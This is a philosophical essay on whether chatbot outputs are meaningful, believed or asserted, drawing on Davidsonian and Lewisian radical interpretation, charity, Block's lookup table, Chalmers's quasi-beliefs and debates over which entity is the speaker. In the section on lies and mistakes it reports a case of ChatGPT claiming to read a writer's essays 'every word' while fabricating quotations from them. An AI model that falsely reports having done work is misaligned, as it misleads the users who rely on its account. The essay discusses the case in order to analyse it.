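# Charity, retraction and the attribution of assertions to language models

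## Sentence meaning, belief and assertion in a language model's answer

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. A chatbot is a language model that a company has trained further and offers to the public for conversation. Suppose a user asks a chatbot, "What is the capital of Spain?", and it outputs "Madrid is the capital of Spain." Most users would call that answer true. Philosophers treat the output as a test case because it is unclear how much of what we would say about a person who gave this answer also applies to the chatbot.

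When a chatbot answers that Madrid is the capital of Spain, three questions are easy to confuse. Does the sentence have its ordinary meaning, so that it is true if Madrid is the capital and false if another city is? (Philosophers call what the world must be like for a sentence to be true its truth conditions.) Does the system believe that Madrid is the capital? And does it assert this, that is, put it forward as true? The example comes from *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić 2026), which addresses only the first question. It sets aside, as harder, the question of whether Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, itself means that Madrid is the capital.

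### The same words from human speakers

A pupil who reads "Madrid is the capital of Spain" off a worksheet says a meaningful English sentence and may well believe it, but she isn't claiming anything. Williams and Bayne (2024) make the same point in *Chatting with Bots* with "N'djamena is the capital of Chad", which someone might say to practise the pronunciation or to test a microphone. Actors can say sentences they know to be false. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion*, an actor says on stage that he is in the biology department. His character asserts this, but nobody in the audience takes the actor to believe it.

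A liar, by contrast, does assert. If a local tells a tourist that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, the sentence has to keep its ordinary meaning for the lie to work. The local believes something else, but he has still made a claim for which the tourist can hold him responsible. A speaker can also assert something without believing it and without deceit. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey describes a teacher, Stella, who firmly believes in creationism but recognises that the evidence favours evolution, so she tells her class that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. Guessing is a less clear case. A quiz contestant who shrugs and says "Madrid?" puts an answer forward more weakly than someone who asserts it, and she may not have made up her mind.

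Even the meaning of the words can differ from what the speaker has in mind. Stone and Stojnić imagine a doctor who accidentally sends a nurse a text meant for his own child, about a test at 4pm. The nurse carries out a procedure at four, and can fairly say that she followed the doctor's instructions. She could understand the message from its words, although he never intended to tell her anything.

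G. E. Moore raised a puzzle in 1942 that shows a link between asserting and believing. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" can be true, since it can rain without the speaker believing it, yet nobody can sensibly assert it. The usual explanation is that asserting something represents the speaker as believing it, and the second half of the sentence then takes this back. Reading a sentence aloud doesn't imply that the reader believes it. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) used this difference to test whether language models distinguish asserting from reading aloud when they judge someone else's speech. They gave twelve models a story in which a speaker, Robin, sincerely states "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that", and another in which she reads the first half from a worksheet and adds the rest as her own comment. They then asked the models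 whether what Robin says makes sense.

Reading aloud raised the share of "yes" answers by an average of 53 percentage points when the models wrote out their reasoning first, and by 40 when they didn't. For an unproblematic control sentence, the share rose by 6 points with written reasoning and 15 without. For a paradoxical sentence that was not on the worksheet, it fell by 4 points with written reasoning and rose by 10 without. So the models' verdicts do follow the difference between reading a sentence and asserting it. But some of the models mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their written reasoning, and Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences. However a model reaches it, a correct verdict on Robin's speech act doesn't show that the model performs speech acts of its own.

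These human cases show that meaning, belief and assertion are different things, but every speaker in them has many beliefs and makes assertions at other times. The cases therefore leave open whether a system could regularly produce meaningful sentences without ever believing or asserting anything.

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, argue that OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT has understanding, knowledge, beliefs, intentions and goals, and that it performs speech acts. They start from what they regard as a plain observation: when asked for the capital of France, ChatGPT understands the question and correctly answers that it is Paris. They reason that anything that understands questions in English knows what English words mean, and that anything that reliably gives correct answers on a topic knows things about it and therefore believes them. Answering is also a speech act, hence an action,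 and actions come with intentions and goals. Cappelen and Dever claim only that each of these steps is reasonable, not that the links hold by metaphysical necessity. *Are language models rational?* (2024) contains a shorter version of the argument, which moves from correct answers about the French capital to knowledge, and from knowledge to belief.

The obvious objection is to the opening observation. Someone who doubts that chatbots believe or assert anything will also doubt that they "understand" and "answer" in the full sense, and will say that the observation already assumes the conclusion. Cappelen and Dever expect this objection and spend much of the book on it. Other philosophers accept some of the claims. Stone and Stojnić think that the Madrid sentence is meaningful and true whether or not there is a mind behind it. Williams and Bayne treat chatbots' answers as borderline cases of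 assertion, somewhat like a toddler's answer of "zoo!" to a question about their day.

### How a chatbot produces the sentence

Some of these disagreements turn on how the systems work. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, give an account for philosophers. A neural network consists of many simple computing units with connections between them, and each connection has a number, its weight, which governs how much one unit affects the next. Training means adjusting the weights little by little until the network does its task well. A language model's task is prediction. It works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each possible next token it computes a probability given the tokens so far:

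P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

To generate text, the software picks a next token, adds it to the end, and runs the network again on the longer sequence.

Training on text, often trillions of words of it, produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but converses poorly. Given the prompt "What is the capital of Spain?", it may continue with "What is the capital of Portugal?", since lists of quiz questions are common in its training text. Developers therefore train it further on examples of prompts with suitable responses, and then on responses that people have ranked, so that it comes to favour outputs those people found helpful, honest and harmless. This further training matters to the argument about assertion because Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn, whose view Williams and Bayne report, hold that a base model's outputs may have only the function of being probable, while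 suitable further training can give them the function of being true or informative.

The network's input is the whole conversation so far, usually with other text that the user did not type. Developers commonly put a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, at the start, and some systems also insert documents retrieved by a search. The Madrid sentence might therefore come entirely from the weights, or it might paraphrase a retrieved web page. A system prompt can also set up a persona, the character that the model presents in a conversation. If the persona is a student who is very bad at geography, "Barcelona" becomes a likely answer.

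The answer also depends on chance. The software typically draws the next token at random according to the network's probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how closely the draw keeps to the most likely tokens. If the network gives "Madrid" a probability of 0.98 where the city's name should appear, about one run in fifty will continue differently, even with the same weights and the same question. Answers to an easy question vary little, but ten runs on a hard one might yield several incompatible answers, and someone who wants to know what the system believes has to decide how to interpret them. Counting how often each answer appears is an imperfect solution, because the counts depend partly on the temperature someone chose.

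The difference between changing a model's input and changing its weights matters for questions about changing one's mind. If a user types "Spain moved its capital to Toledo last week", the input changes, and the next output may well name Toledo. The weights stay the same, and another user who asks for the capital in a new conversation still gets Madrid. Some products keep notes from earlier conversations and insert them into later ones, but this too changes only the input. To change the weights, developers have to train the model again, which can affect every later conversation that anyone has with it.

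### Assertion, revision and retraction

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines asserting as claiming that something is the case. Philosophers since Gottlob Frege have separated what a speaker says, the content, from what she does with it, the force. Someone who says "If Madrid is the capital of Spain, the embassy must be there" doesn't thereby assert that Madrid is the capital, and "Is Madrid the capital of Spain?" turns the same content into a question. Marsili, in *The definition of assertion*, describes an influential view on which asserting something involves committing to its truth, which means taking responsibility for the claim. According to Williams and Bayne, we ordinarily expect someone who asserts that Madrid is the capital to be ready to defend the claim against reasonable challenges and give reasons for it, to avoid flatly contradicting it a moment later, and to withdraw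 it if it proves unsupported.

Revision is a change in what a speaker or system accepts, whether or not it announces the change. Retraction is the speech act of withdrawing an earlier claim, as with "I take that back." In *Actually, Scratch That!*, Caponetto analyses retraction as an act that operates on an earlier act and cancels the responsibilities that came with it. After retracting a claim, a speaker no longer has to give reasons for it, although she still made it. Caponetto adds that a speaker can retract only what she has done. A liar can retract a lie because it was an assertion and committed him to the claim. But if a chatbot never asserted that Madrid is the capital, there is no such assertion for a later "I take that back" to retract.

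Revision and retraction often go together, but not always. *Nevermind* (Bussière-Caraes, Incurvati and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Shannon, who says that Albert should arrive in fifteen minutes. He then texts her that work has held him up. She stops standing by her claim but tells nobody until someone asks an hour later, when she casually mentions the text. Shannon has revised without retracting, whereas a witness who withdraws true testimony under threat retracts without revising.

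It can be hard to tell which of these has happened with a chatbot. Cappelen and Dever describe ChatGPT attributing *The Varieties of Reference* to John McDowell. When a user points out that Gareth Evans wrote it, the chatbot outputs an admission of error, thanks the user and corrects the name. The words are those of a retraction, but the model's weights haven't changed, so if anything was revised, it exists only within that conversation.

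### Lies, mistakes and testimony

In June 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg published screenshots of an exchange in which she had asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. Stone and Stojnić discuss the exchange at length. Guinzburg grew suspicious and asked whether the chatbot was really reading her work. It output "I am actually reading them—every word", along with quotations as evidence. The quoted lines weren't in her essays, and ChatGPT hadn't retrieved them.

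People can complain about this in several ways, each with different assumptions. Someone who calls the output false assumes only that the sentence has its ordinary meaning. As Stone and Stojnić point out, the same is true of someone who uses the engineers' word "hallucination", since nobody can call a quotation fabricated without taking it to be about some real text. Someone who says that ChatGPT was mistaken credits it with a false belief. Someone who says that it lied to Guinzburg assumes meaning, belief and assertion, because on the usual understanding a liar asserts what she believes to be false.

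Writers on the subject don't always argue for the assumptions they need. *The Polite Liar* (2025) gives the example of a model that outputs "The meeting is at 3 PM" without access to a calendar. The paper classes this as an assertion, and on that basis faults the model for presenting itself as well placed to know. If the model asserted nothing, the criticism doesn't apply as it stands. The user could still turn up at the wrong time, and would have a complaint against the company that built a system to produce such sentences.

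Testimony raises the same issue from the hearer's side. People learn most of what they know about foreign capitals by being told, but it is debatable whether someone who learns from a chatbot that Madrid is the capital of Spain has been told anything. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) describes how enthusiasts for language models could reply. They can concede that a chatbot lacks intentions, so its output is at most "quasi-assertion", and still hold that it passes on knowledge as assertion does, because the speaker's state of mind may play no part in how hearers come to know things. The paper relays a comparison with an airport loudspeaker: if an employee's announcement counts as an assertion, why not the same announcement from a computer? The difference hardly matters to a passenger who finds the right gate, but it matters more to one who is sent to the wrong gate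 and wants to know who is answerable. Cappelen and Dever expect such questions about liability and trust to become pressing as medicine, finance and defence come to rely on these systems.

### The interpretationist proposal

Interpretationism, the view that a system has the beliefs and meanings that the best interpretation of it assigns, offers one way to approach the Madrid answer. On the version that Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald state in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. They stress that this view lets very simple creatures have such attitudes and doesn't require consciousness. Donald Davidson and David Lewis worked out procedures for interpreting a speaker from scratch, guided by a principle of charity, the rule that an interpreter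 should find the speaker largely consistent and largely right. An interpreter of a chatbot would consider everything else it does besides producing the single sentence, including whether it also names Madrid when someone asks where the Spanish parliament sits, plans a visit to the Spanish government accordingly, and rejects Barcelona when a user suggests it. If crediting the system with the belief that Madrid is the capital of Spain makes the best sense of all this, then on the interpretationist view it has that belief, and no further fact about its inner workings could show otherwise unless it changed which interpretation was best. Assertion is harder for this method to handle, because a liar and a pupil reading from a worksheet can utter the same sentence with the same meaning and the same disbelief, though only the liar asserts it.

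## How radical interpretation assigns beliefs and meanings

A boat sails past, and someone says to her companion, "Look at that handsome yawl." The companion can see that the boat is a ketch, which has its smaller mast in a different position from a yawl's. The speaker may have misjudged where the mast stands and so have a false belief. Or she may be right about the boat but use "yawl" for what other people call a ketch. Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, thinks the second explanation is more likely if her eyesight is good and she has a clear view.

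Davidson thought that understanding anyone's speech involves the same problem. What a person says depends both on what she believes and on what her words mean, so we could work out either one from what she says if we knew the other. With a friend, we already know most of both. A radical interpreter knows neither at first, and so has to find a way to start without them.

The idea goes back to W. V. Quine, who in 1960 imagined a linguist translating an unfamiliar language from its speakers' behaviour alone. Quine reasoned that because language is a tool for communication, other people must be able to recover the facts about meaning from what they observe (Ludwig 2011, *Donald Davidson*). Davidson adopted this view, which makes radical interpretation more than a technique for finding out what people mean. On this view, if all the interpreter's evidence leaves something about meaning unsettled,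 no further fact would settle it.

### From accepted sentences to truth conditions

The interpreter's evidence is which sentences the speaker holds true (accepts as true) and in what circumstances. We can often tell that someone accepts a sentence without knowing what it means, for instance because she nods when somebody else says it. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas, in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, note that holding true is already an attitude towards meaningful sentences, so Davidson may seem to assume part of what he is trying to explain. He replies that we can know that she accepts a sentence without knowing either what it means or which belief leads her to accept it. Ludwig points out that Davidson still assumes that plainer facts about behaviour could reveal which sentences a speaker holds true. This is a substantial assumption, because liars and actors say things they don't accept.

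From this evidence the interpreter tries to build a theory that gives a truth condition for every sentence in the speaker's language. Each of its results has the form

S is true if and only if p

Here S names one of the speaker's sentences, and p is a sentence in the interpreter's own language that gives the truth condition of S. For example, an English-speaking interpreter of German might conclude that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. The logician Alfred Tarski had used statements of this form to test definitions of truth for formal languages, taking translation for granted. Davidson (1967), in *Truth and Meaning*, instead took truth for granted and hoped to use it to explain meaning. Many sentences are true at some times and false at others, so the full form also mentions a speaker and a time. For instance, "I am tired" is true as spoken by a person at a time if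 and only if that person is tired then.

A list of such statements would never end, because people can understand any number of new sentences. So the theory has to consist of a finite set of rules about words and how they combine, from which the truth conditions of whole sentences follow.

Evidence about accepted sentences doesn't yield such a theory without a further assumption, and Davidson found a model for that assumption in decision theory, the mathematical study of choice. Someone's choice between two bets depends on how likely she thinks the outcomes are and how much she wants the prizes, but an observer sees only the choice. In the 1920s Frank Ramsey showed how to separate the two. The observer finds an event that the bettor treats as a fifty-fifty chance, uses bets on it to measure how much she wants various things, and then uses those measurements to work out how likely she thinks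 other events are. In *Belief and the Basis of Meaning* (1974), Davidson used this analogy to explain how one theory could account for both beliefs and meanings. His interpreter holds belief constant by applying the principle of charity, and then solves for meaning.

### Ten occasions and a dog

Suppose an interpreter observes that a speaker of an unknown language accepts the sentence "Bano ti" on seven of ten occasions and rejects it on the other three.

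| Occasions | What is near | Her response | "A dog is near" | "An animal is near" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | a dog | accepts | true | true |
| 8 | a cat | rejects | false | true |
| 9–10 | no animal | rejects | false | false |

"A dog is near" fits all ten responses. The interpreter can therefore record a correlation:

She holds "Bano ti" true at a time if and only if a dog is near her at that time.

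From this the interpreter infers, provisionally, a truth condition:

"Bano ti" is true as spoken by her at a time if and only if a dog is near her at that time.

The interpreter needs charity to get from the correlation to the truth condition. If "Bano ti" meant "No dog is near" and she were wrong every time about whether a dog was near, she would have responded in exactly the same way. The ten observations don't rule this out, so the interpreter has to assume that she is mostly right about her surroundings.

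"An animal is near" fits nine of the ten responses. It fails on occasion 8, when she rejected the sentence although a cat was near. But the interpreter can keep this interpretation by supposing that she didn't notice the cat and so falsely believed that no animal was near. One oversight in ten occasions is not unusual, so the fact that "A dog is near" fits all ten responses is only a weak reason to prefer it.

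To get further, the interpreter has to look at other sentences. Suppose the speaker accepts "Miro ti" when cats are near, and that she accepted it on occasion 8. Then she did notice the cat. If "Bano ti" still means "An animal is near", she must have believed that a cat was near and that no animal was. To keep that reading, the interpreter has to credit her with either a contradiction or the strange belief that cats aren't animals. But if she had shown no sign of seeing the cat, and had gone on to accept "Bano ti" in front of goats and horses, "An animal is near" would be the better reading, and the first ten occasions would just have happened to include a lot of dogs.

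Philosophers call radical interpretation holistic because the interpreter judges an assignment of beliefs and meanings by how well it does as a whole. A speaker's record of accepting or rejecting a sentence doesn't settle what that sentence means, because the interpreter can always change the meaning and adjust the speaker's beliefs to fit, or do the reverse.

The theory also has to be about more than the observed sentences. Suppose the speaker accepts "Su bano ti" just when she rejects "Bano ti". The interpreter might then propose three rules:

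- "Bano" applies to dogs and "miro" applies to cats.
- A noun followed by "ti" is true as spoken by a person at a time if and only if something to which the noun applies is near that person at that time.
- "Su" followed by a sentence is true if and only if the sentence is not true.

It follows that "Su miro ti" is true if and only if no cat is near. The interpreter has never heard this sentence, so the speaker's response to it tests the interpretation. If the speaker accepts it with a cat on her lap, either the interpreter has misunderstood at least one of the words or the speaker has made a mistake that needs explaining.

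Such tests answer one early objection to Davidson. Because snow is white and grass is green, it is correct but useless to say that "Snow is white" is true if and only if grass is green. Davidson replied that a theory with this result would also have to get every other sentence right, including "That is snow" when the speaker points at a snowdrift, and it is hard to see how it could. Critics then found a harder case, in which the rule for "ti" also requires that the earth moves. Because the earth always moves, the rule would never give a wrong result about when the speaker's sentences are true, yet "Bano ti" surely doesn't mean that a dog is near and the earth moves. Davidson responded by relying more on the constraints of radical interpretation. Ludwig doubts that this is enough, since it isn't clear why even the simplest theory that correctly predicts unobserved cases must be the one that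 gives the meanings.

### How much charity, and of what kind

*Charity, Self Interpretation, and Belief* (Jackman 2003) traces the principle of charity to N. L. Wilson, who proposed that a name refers to whichever individual makes the largest number of the speaker's statements true. Quine turned this into advice for translators, saying that a translation is probably wrong if it makes people sound very silly. Davidson made charity a condition on having beliefs at all. In his view, an interpreter can't check whether a speaker is mostly right before deciding whether to be charitable, because until there is an interpretation there are no identifiable beliefs to check. *Charity Goes Deep* (Avramides 2025) defends him on this point.

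Davidson later distinguished two principles within charity. Coherence is the assumption that the speaker reasons more or less logically, and it counted against the reading on which she believed there was a cat but no animal. Correspondence is the assumption that she responds to the same features of the world as the interpreter would, and it excluded the reading on which she was wrong about dogs ten times out of ten. Davidson sometimes described the aim as maximising agreement between speaker and interpreter, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* calls this misleading. If a speaker has been looking in the wrong direction, the interpreter makes better sense of her by attributing a mistake to her.

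Richard Grandy made such mistakes central in *Reference, Meaning, and Belief* (1973). In his example, Paul arrives at a party and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." The man in front of him is drinking water from a martini glass and isn't a philosopher. The only man at the party who is drinking a martini is a philosopher, but he is in the garden, out of Paul's sight. An interpreter who only wanted to make Paul right would credit him with a true belief about the man in the garden. That would be absurd, since Paul doesn't know that man exists. Under Grandy's principle of humanity, the interpreter should look for a pattern of beliefs, desires and relations to the world as much like her own as possible. Anyone in Paul's position might take water for a martini, so she should credit him with a false belief about the man in front of him.

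Timothy Williamson, in *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007), reaches a similar verdict in another way. He proposes that the right interpretation maximises the speaker's knowledge, rather than the number of her true beliefs. Reading Paul as having a belief about the man in the garden would make him right only by luck, which isn't knowledge, so the proposal gives no reason to prefer that reading. In the dog example, the speaker knows by sight that dogs are near, which favours reading "Bano ti" as about dogs. However, an interpreter who uses this rule must already have a view about what the speaker is in a position to know. Such a view is easy to form about a person looking at a dog, but philosophers disagree about whether a language model trained on text is in a position to know anything.

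Jackman thinks Wilson's original idea can be kept without turning it into a principle of humanity, provided that interpreters weigh beliefs instead of counting them. One belief weighs more than another if the speaker would keep it and give up the other on learning that they conflict. Suppose a man feels drops on his head under an air conditioner and says that it is raining. An interpreter who counted beliefs might take "rain" to include dripping condensation, since this would make his statement true. But if the man learned where the drops came from, he would presumably withdraw the statement and keep his belief that rain falls from clouds, so "rain" has its usual meaning and he was mistaken. On Jackman's version, what a speaker means depends partly on how she would revise her beliefs.

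### Lewis and the physical facts

David Lewis gave the interpreter far more evidence. In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagines a man named Karl and supposes that we know every physical fact about him, including the masses and charges of his particles, his physical history, and which of these facts depend causally on which others. The task is to work out from this what Karl believes, what he wants and what his sentences mean. Nobody will ever know this much about anyone, but Lewis is asking how the physical facts determine the mental ones, not how we find out about other people's minds.

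In Lewis's preferred procedure, the interpreter first uses Karl's behaviour and life history to work out his beliefs and desires, which she describes in her own language. These attitudes should make sense of what Karl does, and they should be roughly what someone with his history ought to believe and want, which is Lewis's version of charity. If Karl whistles, opens the gate and fills a bowl, the interpreter has reason to think he believes a dog is near, even if he hasn't spoken. Some of Karl's attitudes concern speech, such as an expectation that his neighbours will say certain sentences only when those sentences are true. The interpreter uses these attitudes to work out what the sentences mean, and can then state Karl's beliefs in his own language too.

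Davidson didn't think an interpreter could get so far without language, since fine distinctions between beliefs show up only in what people say. A dog's owner can show by whistling that he thinks the dog is near, but hardly that he thinks it will be three years old on Thursday. The two approaches also differ over which facts the interpreter can use. Two systems might accept the same sentences in the same circumstances but be built differently inside, and only Lewis's interpreter has evidence that would tell them apart.

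Lewis came to think that the relevant evidence might include more than the facts about Karl. In his *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983) he wrote that he had stated the problem in "an unduly individualistic way", as if Karl were the only one of his kind.

### McGinn's objection

Colin McGinn denies that interpretation needs charity. In *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, he argues that if Davidson were right, traditional sceptical worries couldn't arise. A sceptic asks how we know that we aren't wrong about nearly everything outside our own minds. If nobody could count as having beliefs without being mostly right, the fact that we have beliefs would rule this out. McGinn finds this absurd and concludes that something must be wrong with the principle of charity. He would first work out what the speaker perceives, or seems to perceive, and only then ascribe beliefs and meanings.

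Suppose the speaker has worn a headset since birth that shows her convincing images of dogs when there are none. On McGinn's method, the interpreter can recognise that she seems to see a dog, infer that she believes there is one, and take "Bano ti" to mean that a dog is near. All her beliefs of this kind are then false, but the interpreter has still understood her. An interpreter following Davidson would look for whatever regularly causes her to accept the sentence. That cause is in the headset, so the interpreter would conclude that her words are about states of the headset and that most of what she says about them is true.

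Davidson could reply that he accepts the consequence McGinn finds absurd. According to Ludwig, one of the main results of Davidson's theory is that no one who has a language can be massively wrong about their surroundings. So McGinn's argument won't persuade anyone who already thinks scepticism rests on a confusion. It has more force for those who find the headset story intelligible as McGinn tells it, with the speaker wrong about dogs rather than right about electronics.

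McGinn's own method also relies on charity. To get from what the speaker seems to see to what she believes, an interpreter has to assume that she generally believes what she seems to see and doesn't constantly contradict herself. These assumptions are close to Davidson's coherence and Grandy's humanity. McGinn's argument instead casts doubt on correspondence, the requirement that the speaker's beliefs be mostly true. His method also may not work for a chatbot that receives only text, because such a chatbot doesn't obviously seem to see or hear anything that an interpreter could start from.

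### Belief, quasi-belief or evidence of belief

Suppose that someone interprets a chatbot successfully, crediting it with the belief about Madrid among many others. Philosophers disagree about what this would show.

For Davidson, a system that an interpreter can understand in this way has beliefs, because facts about belief and meaning don't go beyond what the interpreter's evidence can settle. He didn't mean that fluent text would be enough, and in later work he also required that speaker and interpreter respond to a shared world and to each other. Daniel Dennett requires less. In his intentional stance, an interpreter predicts a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, and expecting it to do whatever would best serve those wants if the beliefs were true. Someone playing against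 a chess computer can predict that it will move its threatened queen without knowing anything about its program. Dennett holds that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in enough variety is a believer in the full sense, even if it has no language and whatever its inner machinery.

David Chalmers uses the same method to reach a weaker conclusion. On his quasi-interpretivism, a system has a quasi-belief that Madrid is the capital of Spain if its behaviour can be interpreted as believing this. Roughly, the interpretation must make sense of what the system does and help to predict its behaviour in a wide range of cases. *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* argues that the language models we interact with are quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. The prefix doesn't mean "fake", since humans have quasi-beliefs too, and Chalmers leaves open whether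 a language model's quasi-beliefs are also genuine beliefs.

Others treat a successful interpretation only as evidence that a system has beliefs. For them, a belief is some kind of inner state, and behaviour is a sign of it, much as symptoms are signs of an illness. Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have mental representations and whether they have suitable dispositions to act, and conclude that the data aren't decisive.

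Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) gives the classic argument against inferring belief from behaviour. Block imagines programmers who store every sensible conversation of up to a certain length in a machine. When a user types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with those words and outputs the next line. When the user replies, it finds a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on. The machine would converse as sensibly as its programmers, and an interpreter could credit it with beliefs about capitals, dogs and everything else. Block concludes that it has no intelligence of its own, because it only looks up its replies, and it seems just as wrong to say that it believes anything.

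No one could build this machine. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10⁴⁰⁰ possible sequences of a hundred words, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Even if only a minute fraction of the sequences made sense, there would be far too many to store. A language model can't be such a table either, since it has vastly fewer weights than the table would need entries. But someone who claims that being interpretable is all there is to having a belief can't dismiss the example as impossible to build, because a claim about what belief is should hold for imaginary machines as well as real ones.

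An interpretationist does better to let the system's inner organisation count towards the best interpretation than to accept that the table has beliefs, which few people will find credible. When a woman changes her mind about the capital of Spain, her answers to dozens of other questions change too, because one belief helps to explain them all. Altering a line in Block's table changes only the machine's reply at that point in that conversation. Lewis's version can take account of this difference, since his interpreter knows how Karl's physical states depend on one another. Anyone who responds in this way gives up the idea that outward behaviour is enough to determine what a system believes, and will also want evidence from inside the network when interpreting a language model.

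The lookup table has quasi-beliefs by definition, but it isn't a counterexample to Chalmers's view, because Chalmers never claimed that quasi-beliefs must be beliefs. It does show how little the term commits anyone to. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, makes a similar complaint about ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turned users' remarks back into questions. Congdon suggests that ELIZA would have a quasi-desire to know more about its user, even though the difference between ELIZA and a language model doesn't feel like a mere matter of degree. But ELIZA is a poor example. A system that wanted to know more about you would remember what you had said and follow it up. ELIZA mostly didn't, so the interpretation fails in the wide range of cases that Chalmers's definition requires. Congdon is more convincing in saying that philosophers will eventually have to determine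 whether a language model has a quasi-belief or an actual one.

In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, DeVita argues that the whole approach attributes too much. Under the intentional stance, we would say that the chess computer Deep Blue knows how to play chess, and we could explain a robot vacuum's movements by saying that it wants to survey the flat for dust. Such explanations may account for the behaviour, but DeVita thinks they don't describe what is happening inside the system. Words like "believe" and "want" come from describing creatures with brains, and applying them to AI systems implies that these systems have the same kinds of states.

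The robot vacuum is a weaker objection to interpretationism than DeVita suggests. A few rules about walls, dirt and battery charge predict what it does just as well as talk of wants, so the psychological explanation is unnecessary. Nobody has comparably simple rules that predict what a chatbot will say about Spain, its parliament and a visit to its government. The two sides also dispute whether the word "believe" implies anything about brains. An interpretationist thinks that it implies only a pattern in what a system does, and DeVita needs an independent argument that this is wrong.

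DeVita proposes to replace psychological terms with diagrams called cognitive graphs. In the graph that replaces knowledge, a query leads to an information base derived from training data, and then to an output. The graph that replaces belief adds a degree of certainty between 0 and 1. This vocabulary is more neutral, but it leaves out the hardest part of the problem. The graphs label the items in the information base but don't show how to find out what each item represents, or what makes it about Madrid rather than Barcelona. Radical interpretation, whatever its faults, is an attempt to answer these questions.

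The charge of over-attribution has less force against Chalmers, because attributing a quasi-belief implies nothing about brains or consciousness. DeVita objects instead that explanations in terms of quasi-beliefs are psychological only in name. These explanations can still be useful, because they yield predictions about a chatbot's outputs that anyone can check.

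## Which speaker is being interpreted, and on what evidence

In the dog example, the interpreter could see who was speaking, and the speaker had no obvious reason to pretend. With a chatbot, the speaker's identity and sincerity are harder to judge, because millions of people may be using the same model at once and a prompt can make it play almost any character. So before applying the principle of charity, an interpreter has to decide which answers come from the same speaker, and which of those show what that speaker holds true.

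### Weights, servers and conversations

The obvious candidate for the speaker is the model, meaning the network with its weights. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, describe three reasons why Chalmers rejects this candidate. First, a model is an abstract mathematical function, which could exist without running on a computer. Second, it doesn't change during a conversation, whereas whatever we are talking to seems to. Third, it behaves so differently in different contexts that no single set of beliefs and desires fits everything it does. For an interpretationist, the third problem is the most serious.

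A copy of the model running on particular hardware is a concrete candidate for the speaker, but data centres often spread a conversation over several machines. If one message went to a server in New York, the next to Texas and the third to California, the user would have talked to three speakers in a few minutes. The same hardware also handles many people's conversations at once, so its outputs may be no more consistent than the model's.

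Chalmers instead thinks the speaker should last as long as the conversation. One candidate is a virtual instance, which is the model as it runs on one conversation, whichever machines do the computing. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* relays his comparison with an Amazon shopping cart, which keeps a shopper's items even though computers around the world maintain it. But some products switch models during a conversation, for instance by sending a hard question to a slower model that reasons at length. To allow for this, Chalmers identifies the speaker with a thread, a series of virtual instances in which each takes over the conversation so far from the one before. A thread lasts through the whole conversation, though it may span several models and many machines.

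On a common view, a person stays the same over time because her memories, beliefs and character carry over from one moment to the next. Jonathan Birch thinks that nothing in a chatbot persists in this way. He argues that the only links between successive steps of a chatbot's computation are the transcript and the similarity of the weights, and he calls the apparent speaker a "persisting interlocutor illusion". Keeling and Street (2026) describe this as illusionism about characters, the view that the character exists only as a projection in the user's mind and so has no beliefs.

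Beckmann and Butlin reply that much more than the transcript carries over from one step to the next. As the network processes each token, it stores lists of numbers that encode information about that token in its context, and components called attention heads retrieve the relevant information at later steps. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000 connections to earlier tokens (8 heads in each of 80 layers, for each of 100 tokens). They conclude that the virtual instance is a better candidate than the thread, even where a product switches models.

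Their reply is less decisive than the numbers make it look. The stored information depends only on the weights and the text so far, so an operator could delete it, recompute it from the transcript and continue the conversation as if nothing had happened. Birch can therefore say that the transcript and the weights were already enough.

An interpretationist doesn't have to settle this dispute, because she can ask which choice of speaker gives the best predictions, as Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman do. They look for entities whose behaviour we can predict by crediting them with coherent and fairly simple beliefs and desires, without dividing the system too finely. In a comment on a post by the Substack writer pauldfr, Goldstein says that these entities correspond roughly to conversations, each with its own beliefs and desires. He suspects that much talk of role play comes from a misguided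 search for one set of beliefs for the whole model. He also compares beliefs to tectonic plates, which exist if and only if they are part of the best theory of geology. On this view, a conversation best explained by beliefs really has them, so Chalmers's more cautious "quasi-beliefs" are unnecessary.

### Role play and personas

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe chatbots differently. The hidden prompt at the start of a conversation works like the opening of a script, and the model continues it as the character in the script plausibly would. If the script describes a knowledgeable assistant and the user asks for the capital of France, the model stays in character by answering "Paris". At any point, many characters are compatible with the conversation so far. Each new line rules some of them out, but the model doesn't choose one well-defined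 character in advance.

Their analogy is the game of twenty questions. A person who plays it thinks of an object and sticks to it. A chatbot that has agreed to think of an object typically hasn't chosen one, and gives answers that are consistent with its earlier ones. A user can check this by asking for the object at the end and regenerating the reply several times. The chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the answers.

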